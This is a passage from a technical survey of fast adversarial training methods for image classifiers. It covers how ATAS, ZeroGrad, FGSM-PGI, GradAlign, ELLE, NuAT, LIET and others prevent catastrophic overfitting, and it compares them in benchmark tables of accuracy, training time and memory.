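| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Search, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The search added about a fifth to the training time, because its checks need only forward passes. To test whether smaller perturbations alone explained the result, the researchers trained FGSM-RS with each epoch's budget set to the search's average perturbation in that epoch. It still collapsed, so reducing the average perturbation was not enough to prevent the failure.

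The search did poorly in later tests. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues measured 33.01% accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 and 1.88% at 16/255. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, Huang and colleagues found an AutoAttack accuracy of 1.09% for a ResNet-18 and zero for a WideResNet.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried multiplying the FGSM-RS perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. This required no extra passes, avoided collapse at every budget and produced more robust models than the search did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Training on a variety of step sizes may therefore matter more than finding the right one for each image.

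### Step sizes based on the gradient

ATAS, the 2022 method of Huang and colleagues, takes smaller steps on images with long gradients, which are the most likely to trigger a collapse. For each image it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length and computes the step size α from it:

v ← β · v + (1 − β) · ‖∇ₓL‖²

α = γ / (c + √v)

On CIFAR, β is 0.5, c is 0.01 and γ is c · 16/255. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when it is 0.03. The attack already computes the gradient, so the adjustment needs no extra passes.

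A small step from a random start often can't reach the edge of the budget. ATAS therefore starts from the perturbation it saved for the same image in the previous epoch, so that several small steps can add up. An older method, ATTA, uses the same saved starts with a fixed step size, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues reported these AutoAttack accuracies, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 2/255 on ImageNet:

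| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 42.95% | 0.00% | 19.73% | 43.58% |
| ATTA | 42.51% | 46.84% | 21.03% | 45.00% |
| ATAS | 45.38% | 48.72% | 22.62% | 46.01% |
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 51.27% | 23.04% | – |

On the WideResNet, saved starts alone prevented the collapse, and adaptive steps then added about two points. The ResNet-18 came within a point of PGD-10 training in a quarter of the time, while the WideResNet was 2.6 points behind. The results hardly changed when Huang and colleagues varied γ and c. They also proved a better convergence bound for adaptive steps than for fixed ones. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the image, which is not true of deep networks.

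Researchers are still exploring ways to adapt the attack to each image. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) studies the effect of varying the perturbation and the training target with the network's confidence in the image.

### ZeroGrad: dropping the smallest gradients

ZeroGrad, which Golgooni and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the pixels with the smallest gradients out of the gradient step, because their signs are unstable:

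1. Start from random noise within the budget, as in FGSM-RS, and compute the image gradient.
2. For each image, set the smallest fraction q of the gradient values to zero, ignoring their signs when ranking them.
3. Take a step of 2ε along the sign of the remaining gradient, then clip to the budget.

The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient is set to zero keeps its random starting value. Every other pixel ends at the edge of the budget, because a step of 2ε spans the whole permitted range. With q = 0.35 and a budget of 8/255, the average change per pixel should be 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 8 = 6.6 levels, and Golgooni and colleagues measured 6.5. FGSM-RS collapses with a step of 2ε.

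A comparison with PGD-10 suggests that the smallest gradients are the least reliable. One epoch before a network trained with plain FGSM collapsed, the FGSM and PGD perturbations had different signs at 17.6% of the pixels. When the researchers dropped the smallest 40% of the gradients, the signs still differed at only 6.5% of all pixels. The signs must therefore have differed at about 28% of the dropped pixels, compared with 11% of the others.

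MultiGrad, a variant in the same paper, identifies unreliable pixels more directly. It computes gradients from three random starts and moves only the pixels whose gradients have the same sign in all three. This takes four passes per update instead of two, but the three attack passes can run in parallel.

On a ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ZeroGrad reached 47.55% accuracy under PGD-50 and MultiGrad reached 47.85%. FGSM-RS reached 45.10% under the same attack, and PGD-10 training reached 50.04%. ZeroGrad took 22.6 minutes to train, almost the same as FGSM-RS, while MultiGrad took 43.9 minutes. Under AutoAttack, ZeroGrad scored 43.48% and MultiGrad 44.39%.

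ZeroGrad's main difficulty is choosing q. Training can collapse if q is too low, but raising q weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced PGD-50 accuracy from 48.00% to 45.98%. Longer training and WideResNets need a higher q. On SVHN, q had to be 0.7, possibly because much of each photograph is background. The ZeroGrad network on SVHN scored 39.42% under PGD-50 but only 30.07% under AutoAttack, a gap that suggests some gradient masking.

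Large budgets are even harder. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad with a smaller step size and q = 0.6 reached 19.29% accuracy under PGD-50, about ten points below the published result for GradAlign. MultiGrad collapsed at that budget with its usual step size.

### FGSM-PGI: starting from saved perturbations

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared how often the training attacks of different methods succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with FGSM-RS, and robustness disappeared at the same time. PGD-2 training lasted 110 epochs without a collapse. Its second step is equivalent to FGSM from a start that is already adversarial, but finding that start takes an extra pass. Jia and colleagues replaced this pass with perturbations saved earlier in training. Their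 method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions:

- FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, which belong to other images.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch.
- FGSM-MEP also takes into account the gradient signs from all earlier epochs.

For the third version, let η be the saved start, s the sign of the gradient at x + η, and g a running total of signs:

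g ← μ · g + s

δ = Π(η + α · s)

η ← Π(η + α · sign(g))

The network trains on x + δ, and the next epoch starts from the new η. Suppose μ is 0.8 and a pixel's gradient is positive in the first two epochs and negative in the third. The running total is 1, then 1.8, then 0.44. In the third epoch, the training perturbation moves down with the current gradient, but the saved start still moves up because the running total is positive.

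If μ is 0.5 or less, the earlier signs together can never outweigh the newest one, so under the published formula FGSM-MEP behaves exactly like FGSM-EP.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, none of the three versions collapsed:

| Version | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-BP | 83.09% | 53.33% | 47.17% |
| FGSM-EP | 81.27% | 53.63% | 46.83% |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.72% | 54.17% | 49.00% |

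These scores are from the end of training, which took 73 minutes for each version. FGSM-BP did about as well as FGSM-EP, so it seems to matter little whether the start was computed for the same image. Wong and colleagues had found starts from the previous batch slightly worse than random ones. Some of FGSM-PGI's robustness probably comes from an added loss term, which penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs on x + η and x + δ.

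### Why saved perturbations take so much memory

Methods such as FGSM-EP and ATAS save a perturbation for every training image, and each perturbation has as many values as its image. The memory they need therefore grows with the number of images and their resolution. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the saved perturbations take 0.6 GB at four bytes per value. FGSM-MEP also saves the running total g, which doubles the amount.

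Storing a perturbation for each of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images at a resolution of 224×224 would take roughly 770 GB. That is far more than a graphics card holds, and reading the perturbations from disk would slow training considerably. Huang and colleagues shrank each perturbation to 32×32 for storage and enlarged it before use. This cuts storage 49-fold, to about 16 GB, but loses fine detail.

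FGSM-BP avoids the problem because it saves only one batch. The follow-up paper *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) also describes the other versions as using extra memory to avoid extra gradient computations.

### FGSM-UAP: sharing perturbations between images

Training normally crops and flips images at random, so an image looks slightly different in each epoch. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, pointed out that a perturbation saved by FGSM-PGI is therefore not specific to one fixed input. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by computing perturbations for original images and adding them to altered copies. FGSM and PGD perturbations were much less effective on the copies, while FGSM-PGI perturbations worked about as well as on the originals. They concluded that FGSM-PGI in effect learns a small universal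 perturbation for each image and its variants.

ATAS instead handles the same problem by cropping and flipping the saved perturbation along with the image and by resetting all perturbations every few epochs.

If a saved perturbation works for many versions of an image, it may also work for similar images. Pan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing perturbations between images in FGSM-UAP. The simplest uses one perturbation for the whole dataset, and another uses one per class. The third trains a small auxiliary network on the classifier's internal features to assign each image to one of a fixed number of perturbations (50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 300 for Tiny-ImageNet). In every case, the shared perturbation accumulates gradient signs as in FGSM-MEP.

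When images share perturbations, memory use no longer depends on the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, storing 50 perturbations takes a thousandth of the memory needed for 50,000. Pan and colleagues report that sharing also improved robustness on all three datasets. Their training includes FGSM-PGI's extra loss term and a weight average, so a high score for FGSM-UAP does not measure the benefit of the starting point alone.

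### LIET: removing label information

Using one starting perturbation per class may be risky because the pattern then depends on the label. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had induced catastrophic overfitting by adding class-specific patterns to images. Their patterns stayed fixed and made classification easier, whereas FGSM-UAP updates its patterns to make classification harder. But if a network learns to recognise the pattern, it can still infer the class from the pattern alone.

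*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (ICCV 2025) starts from the view that single-step perturbations contain label information even without such sharing. This view is close to the backdoor account of the collapse. The paper also finds that, after a collapse, label information from some images can transfer to others.

Adding a perturbation to a plain gray image is a simple way to test it for label information, because the gray image has no content of its own. If a perturbation computed for a picture of a car makes the network classify the gray image as a car, the class must come from the perturbation. The paper's method, LIET, uses a gray image in training and removes transferable label information from the attack's starting point, so that the network is less likely to rely on the perturbation instead of the picture.

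## Preventing the failure by changing the loss or the weights

A single-step attack also stays effective if the loss is smooth enough for one gradient to give the right direction throughout the perturbation budget. Several methods therefore keep a simple attack and add a penalty to the training loss. Another method replaces the network's weights when a collapse begins.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that gradient alignment drops sharply during a collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, trains on ordinary FGSM examples and adds a penalty for low alignment:

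penalty = λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The cosine is the alignment measure defined earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is (0.05, −0.02) at the original image and (0.065, 0.025) after a random change of (+3, +1). The cosine between them is 0.73, so the penalty is 0.27λ. The two gradients differ only because of the term 0.015ab in the loss. If training halves that coefficient, the penalty falls to 0.09λ. If training removes the term, the penalty is zero and FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly.

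The penalty takes a lot of compute because it is calculated from image gradients, which each weight update must then differentiate with respect to the weights. For a loss of w²x, with one weight w and one pixel x, the image gradient is w², and the update needs its derivative, 2w. In a deep network, this means recording the backward pass that produced each image gradient and then backpropagating through it, a method called double backpropagation.

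GradAlign roughly doubles or triples the training time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown on average. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30-epoch runs took 5.06 minutes with FGSM training and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign.

GradAlign is most useful at large budgets. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over three seeds:

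| Training | Seconds per epoch | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 11.0 | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 11.0 | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% | 8.30% |
| GradAlign | 36.1 | 47.77% | 34.87% | 27.90% | 11.53% |
| PGD-10 (PGD-20 at 32/255) | 59.1 | 50.67% | 38.60% | 29.34% | 16.10% |

GradAlign was the only existing single-step method in this comparison that did not collapse at any of the four budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw no collapse at 24/255 or 32/255, and adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 training prevented collapse at 16/255. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a useful network, as the one trained with GradAlign at 32/255 classified only 25% of clean images correctly.

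Choosing λ also becomes harder as the budget grows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven values between 0.25 and 16 at a budget of 26/255, and only λ = 1 avoided both a collapse and a network that gives every image the same label. When a network's output is nearly constant, its gradients are close to zero and can point in almost any direction. In runs with λ = 8, the measured misalignment rose to 1 for such networks, even though a constant function is perfectly linear.

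Long training can also make the default settings fail. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw GradAlign collapse at 8/255, 16/255 and 18/255 with one 200-epoch learning rate schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found no collapse in runs of the same length.

### ELLE: testing linearity without a second differentiation

Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed a cheaper penalty, ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement), which uses loss values instead of gradients. If a function is linear, its value anywhere on the line between two points is the matching weighted average of its values at the ends. For each training image, ELLE checks this as follows:

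1. Draw two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point between them, x_c = (1 − α) · xₐ + α · x_b.
3. Compute the gap L(x_c) − (1 − α) · L(xₐ) − α · L(x_b).
4. Add λ times the squared gap to the loss on the FGSM example.

Suppose the random points in the two-pixel example are at changes of (−4, −4) and (4, 4), and α is 0.5. The two points have losses of 2.12 and 2.36, which average 2.24, but the loss at the point halfway between them is 2.00. The gap is −0.24, and its square is 0.058. If the points differed only in the first pixel, the gap would be zero, because this loss is linear in each pixel separately. A single draw can therefore miss curvature, but training draws new points for every image in every epoch.

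The gap approximates the curvature of the loss. If v = xₐ − x_b and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, the size of the gap is about α(1 − α)/2 · vᵀHv. In the example, this is 0.125 × 1.92 = 0.24, which is exact because the loss has no terms above second order.

ELLE needs forward passes on three extra points per image, which takes more memory, but it avoids double backpropagation. The 30-epoch run took 6.29 minutes, 24% longer than FGSM training and 60% shorter than GradAlign.

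In the first 15 epochs of one comparison, the squared gap was about ten times as large under plain FGSM training as with ELLE, yet FGSM training had not collapsed. This suggested that the penalty is not needed all the time, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried applying it selectively. This version, ELLE-A, starts with λ at zero. It raises λ to its maximum whenever the squared gap is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and otherwise shrinks λ a little at each update. The researchers reported these AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10:

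| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 27.13% | 18.28% | 13.82% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 28.17% | 18.03% | 13.58% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 28.63% | 17.46% | 9.96% |
| N-FGSM | 44.81% | 30.56% | 20.59% | 11.39% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.05% | 30.61% | 20.48% | 14.15% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 33.55% | 24.77% | 16.26% |

GradAlign's 9.96% at 22/255 is what a network would score by predicting the same one of ten classes every time. Up to 16/255, N-FGSM outperformed ELLE and gained almost nothing from adding ELLE-A. The penalty helps mainly where N-FGSM becomes unstable. On a WideResNet at 26/255, ELLE-A raised N-FGSM's accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22%. In 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness, while ELLE showed only robust overfitting.

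The results on ImageNet were similar. At 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD-50 from 13.32% to 14.58%. At 2/255, where collapse is not a problem, adding it lowered accuracy from 44.54% to 42.20%.

Linearity alone does not make a network robust. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on clean SVHN images with the ELLE penalty, accuracy under PGD-20 at 12/255 was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% when they also used FGSM examples.

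The squared gaps are tiny, so λ has to be large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000, and ELLE still collapsed in some of their CIFAR-10 tests with λ = 1,000. *SORA* nevertheless uses λ = 1,000 for all its ELLE runs, citing the original recommendation, and warns that a higher value can cause numerical overflow in the weights. A poor ELLE score at that setting may be due more to the choice of λ than to the method.

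### NuAT: matching outputs across a batch

High local linearity may be enough to prevent a collapse, but it isn't necessary, as Sivashankar and Selvam concluded from their small network. Other penalties limit how much the attack changes the network's outputs. The earlier guided adversarial training (GAT) penalises the squared difference between the outputs for each clean image and its attacked copy. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues argued that this penalty restricts the outputs equally in every direction, which smooths the network more than robustness requires.

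Their method, NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training), considers the whole batch at once:

loss = cross-entropy(clean images) + λ · ‖Z_adv − Z_clean‖\*

Each Z is a matrix of logits with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. The ordinary loss applies to the clean images, so the attacked images affect training only through the penalty.

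Two pictures of cars show how the nuclear norm differs from a sum of squares. Suppose the attack raises one wrong logit by 2 in each picture and leaves the others unchanged:

| Changed logits | Sum of squares | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck in both pictures | 8 | 2.83 and 0 | 2.83 |
| Truck in one, frog in the other | 8 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

For output changes of a given size, a squared penalty is the same whether the changes point in the same direction or in different directions. The nuclear norm is larger when they point in different directions, so training with it favours a network whose outputs change in only a few shared directions.

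NuAT's attack uses the same term for the opposite purpose. Starting from random noise, it takes one FGSM step that increases the cross-entropy plus the nuclear norm, which pushes the images towards a variety of wrong classes. On alternate batches it leaves out the nuclear norm to vary the attack further. Sriramanan and colleagues found that, on a normally trained ResNet-18, the nuclear-norm attack was stronger than one based on the sum of squares and spread the misclassifications more evenly over the classes.

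The paper's *Supplementary Material* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2021) gives training times and AutoAttack accuracies for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Epochs | Hours | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 1.58 | 43.10% |
| GAT | 85 | 7.74 | 50.12% |
| NuAT | 55 | 5.38 | 50.81% |
| NuAT with weight average | 50 | 4.90 | 53.36% |
| PGD | 200 | 59.11 | 52.19% |

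NuAT took an eleventh of the time of PGD training. It was three times as fast per epoch, and much of the total saving came from running fewer epochs. Its lead over PGD training comes from using the weight average as the final network, which PGD training did not do.

Training can still collapse with the penalty. On a ResNet-18, NuAT's default maximum λ is 4.5, and training failed at 7 or above. It also collapsed when the nuclear norm had too little weight in the attack. A hybrid version therefore compares the clean loss on each batch with the previous epoch's average and switches to a two-step attack if the loss has dropped suddenly. This version reached 54.85% after 80 epochs, which took 10.33 hours.

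### AAER: penalising attacks that backfire

Lin and colleagues focused on training images for which the attack step lowers the loss. They call these abnormal adversarial examples. The FGSM step in the two-pixel example produces one.

Such examples are rare in a healthy network. In an FGSM-RS run at 16/255, their number grew 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the next epoch. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 batches. Lin and colleagues argue that training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

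Their penalty, AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularization), combines three measurements:

penalty = (n/m) · (λ₁ · D + λ₂ · V)

Here n is the number of abnormal examples among the m images in the batch, and D is the average amount by which the attack lowers their loss. V is the average squared distance between the logits before and after the attack step for abnormal examples, minus the same average for the others, or zero if the difference is negative.

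Suppose 4 of 128 images are abnormal, with D = 0.4 and V = 3. The published weights for FGSM-RS at 8/255 are λ₁ = 2.5 and λ₂ = 1.5, so the penalty is 4/128 × (2.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 3) = 0.17. With 40 abnormal images and the same D and V, it would be 1.72.

A small change in the weights usually leaves the count n unchanged, so n provides no gradient of its own and can only scale the other terms. This fits what Lin and colleagues found when they removed parts of the penalty at 16/255. The count alone, D alone and the two together all left robust accuracy at zero. V alone gave 9.77%, V with the count gave 23.29%, and the full penalty gave 23.87%. Including D mainly helped clean accuracy, which rose from 56.65% to 64.56%.

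AAER reuses outputs that training has already computed, so it lengthened an epoch only from 11.0 to 11.2 seconds. Combined with N-FGSM, it reached 28.20% accuracy under PGD-50 at 16/255 and 12.97% at 32/255, slightly more than GradAlign in less than a third of the time. However, Lin and colleagues chose the penalty weights separately for each budget. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, λ₁ was 1.5 at 8/255, 8.5 at 16/255 and 2.75 at 32/255, so these values offer little guidance for choosing a weight at a new budget.

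### Self-knowledge guidance

The penalties above treat all classes alike, but networks learn some classes much more easily than others. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the network's own training record to adjust both the penalty and the labels. Their penalty is the squared difference between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version, multiplied by the network's current accuracy on clean training images of the same class. They reason that clean outputs are a poor guide for the attacked ones if the network hasn't yet learned the class.

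The same accuracy determines how far to soften the label. For m classes, the target probability of the correct class is

κ = min( max( |log c|, κ_min ), 1 )

and each wrong class receives (1 − κ)/(m − 1). With ten classes, the natural logarithm and a minimum κ_min of 0.5, the values are:

| Clean accuracy of the class | Penalty weight | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
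| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.056 |

A class that the network classifies poorly keeps its ordinary label. As accuracy on the class improves, its label becomes softer, which discourages overconfidence.

This resembles distillation in that the network learns from softened targets and matches one set of outputs to another. But there is no separate teacher, and the softened labels carry much less information than a teacher's. In the earlier distillation example, the teacher gave a picture of a car probabilities of 0.665 for car, 0.245 for truck and 0.090 for frog. A relaxed label with the same value for car would give truck and frog 0.168 each, so it wouldn't show which classes look alike. It is also the same for every car at a given stage of training. The clean outputs in the penalty vary from image to image, but they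 come from the network being trained, so its mistakes become part of the target.

On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS reached 20.7% under AutoAttack. The relaxed labels alone raised this to 22.2%, the weighted penalty alone to 23.0%, and the two together to 25.4%. On CIFAR-10, the full method scored 48.6% in 75 minutes, compared with 48.2% in 76 minutes for FGSM-MEP, the version of FGSM-PGI that accumulates past gradient signs. This 0.4-point lead is small, given a standard deviation of 0.28 points over three seeds. The lead was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the full method scored 17.5% and FGSM-MEP 16.6%. The method starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbations, so its memory use does not grow with the dataset. Training remained stable in runs of 40 to 300 epochs.

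Jiang and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce differences between classes, but they report that the weighted penalty improves robustness in the classes with high accuracy and only preserves it in the others, which would increase those differences. A variant sorts the classes into four groups by whether their clean and robust accuracies are above or below average, and gives more weight to groups with fewer classes. The smaller groups usually contain the classes that do well on one measure and poorly on the other. This variant scored 48.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.5% on CIFAR-100.

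### Resetting to the weight average

Pan found that the averaged weights often stay robust while the robustness of the current weights collapses. Pan therefore copies the average back into the network when robustness drops. This works only if training keeps the average robust, so Pan designed the loss and the reset together.

The base loss combines NuAT's penalty with a squared one:

loss = cross-entropy(clean images, smoothed labels) + (γ/B) · ‖Z_clean − Z_adv‖\* + μ · ‖z_clean − z_adv‖²

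B is the batch size, and z is one image's logits. The weights γ and μ rise linearly during training, to 4.0 and 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and to 1.25 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. The attack starts from random noise of half the budget, takes one full FGSM step and clips the result. Each update needs three forward passes. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

For the same sum of squares, the nuclear norm is smallest when all the changes share one direction, as the two-image example shows. Pan describes it the opposite way, as penalising changes that are concentrated in a few directions. This weakens Pan's explanation of why the two penalties work well together, but it does not affect the measured results.

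The reset uses a measurement that the training protocol already makes to select the best checkpoint:

1. After each epoch, measure the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Subtract it from the best such accuracy so far.
3. If the difference exceeds 8 percentage points, replace the current weights with the weight average and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and make no more than five in a run.

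If the best accuracy so far is 55%, a score of 46% triggers a reset and 48% does not. Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Resetting too late can ruin the run, because the average gradually absorbs the damaged weights. With one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the first reset by one epoch and the network finished at 7.94%. Lower thresholds were safer. Even at 3 points, which caused several unnecessary resets, the runs ended between 49.90% and 50.54%.

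With the reset, four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none collapsed. Without it, two of four runs collapsed, to 7.57% and 7.48%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. The reset therefore prevents collapse but does not otherwise improve robustness.

The evidence for the reset is weaker than these averages suggest. Only one of the four protected runs triggered it. One of the two seeds that collapsed without protection avoided collapse in the protected version without any reset, so chance accounts for part of the difference. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, and that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Stronger support comes from a control on the seed that did need resets. A single reset at a fixed epoch, with no trigger, brought it to 49.99%, while switching to a different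 loss when the trigger fired, instead of resetting the weights, left it at 7.05%.

On CIFAR-100, the method averaged 27.15% over four seeds, a quarter of a point above PGD training with a weight average. The reset never triggered there, so the result comes entirely from the base loss. The result also depends heavily on γ, and one run with the CIFAR-10 value of 4.0 scored only 11.20%. Pan found the loss weights through small sweeps and reports their AutoAttack accuracies. If those scores guided the choice of weights, that selection may explain some of the narrow lead.

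In plain FGSM training, the reset cannot prevent the failure because the average drifts along with the weights. The final network reached 38.34%, about the same as the weight average of an FGSM run without resets. When Pan removed the limit on the number of resets, the rule triggered 68 in 100 epochs. Continuously pulling the weights towards the average did worse, ending at 0.00%.

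## Fast methods compared under equal conditions

The published scores of the fast methods are hard to compare because each team chose its own network, schedule and extras. For example, N-FGSM's main results come from 30-epoch runs, while NuAT's best single-step result comes from a 50-epoch run with weight averaging. In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark. They reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all under the same rules.

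### The rules

Pan and Yao use each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet. All methods train for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate schedule and batch size, and none may use extra or synthetic images. Pan and Yao run each method with three random seeds. After every epoch, they measure PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and they use the checkpoint with the highest accuracy for the final tests.

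They also say that every run uses a weight average and label smoothing of 0.4, but their results include two versions of PGD training, and only one has weight averaging in its name. On CIFAR-10, that version reaches 50.49% under AutoAttack. The other reaches 44.33% and uses slightly less memory, which is consistent with keeping no second copy of the weights. The averaged version is therefore the fairer reference for the fast methods, and beating the other version is only weak evidence that a fast method performs well.

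Pan and Yao also co-authored the papers on LIET and FGSM-UAP, two of the methods they compare. They have published their code and settings, so other researchers can check the results.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The first column of results gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds:

| Training | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with weight average | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |
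| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| Free training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |

LIET comes within half a point of the robust accuracy of averaged PGD training and takes 37% as long to train. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are within 0.21 points of each other, or about 21 of the 10,000 test images, so three seeds are not enough to rank them. Their clean accuracy is one to three points below the 82.36% that averaged PGD training reaches.

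The fastest method in the benchmark is FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly. It reached 48.64% in 1,824 seconds. LIET scored 1.4 points higher but took 43% longer to train.

### What changes on harder datasets

Tiny-ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels as those in the CIFAR datasets. Time and memory in this table are for Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Hours | Memory |
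| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with weight average | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7.9 | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 26.64% | 19.88% | 3.2 | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | 19.55% | 3.1 | 18.57 GB |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 17.87% | 10.0 | 6.76 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 18.79% | 2.3 | 4.56 GB |
| Free training | 21.76% | 13.51% | 2.3 | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42% | 16.33% | 2.3 | 4.56 GB |
| NuAT | 14.41% | 10.20% | 4.3 | 6.58 GB |

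NuAT drops from the top of the fast methods to the bottom of the table. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. The weight of its nuclear-norm penalty may be the cause. Pan later found that a weight of 4.0 also hurt a related loss on Tiny-ImageNet, which reached only 7.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the weight reduced to 1.0, the same loss averaged 20.47%, more than any method in the table.

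GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was also 25% slower than averaged PGD training and two points less robust, so it was no longer useful as a fast method.

FGSM-PGI needs four times as much memory as N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet because it stores perturbations. For 100,000 training images, the perturbations and the running total of gradient signs should take 9.8 GB, and temporary copies probably account for the rest of the 14 GB difference. LIET is just as robust without this storage.

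LIET's scores on these datasets came with lower clean accuracy than averaged PGD training, at 50.47% compared with 57.62% on CIFAR-100 and 44.80% compared with 48.07% on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET's lead of 0.11 points under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between seeds, so the two methods are about equally robust there.

### The speedup and the number of PGD steps

Based on the number of passes, PGD-7 training should take 4 times as long as FGSM training, and PGD-10 training 5.5 times as long. Pan and Yao measured a factor of 3.5 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they do not report how many steps their PGD baseline used.

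The PGD-10 check after each epoch may explain part of the difference, because it adds the same time to every run. On CIFAR-10 it takes about 80 passes. If the reported times include it, the expected factor falls to 3.7 for PGD-7 and 5.1 for PGD-10. A seven-step baseline therefore fits the measurements better than a ten-step one. A ten-step baseline would be slower and might be a little more robust.

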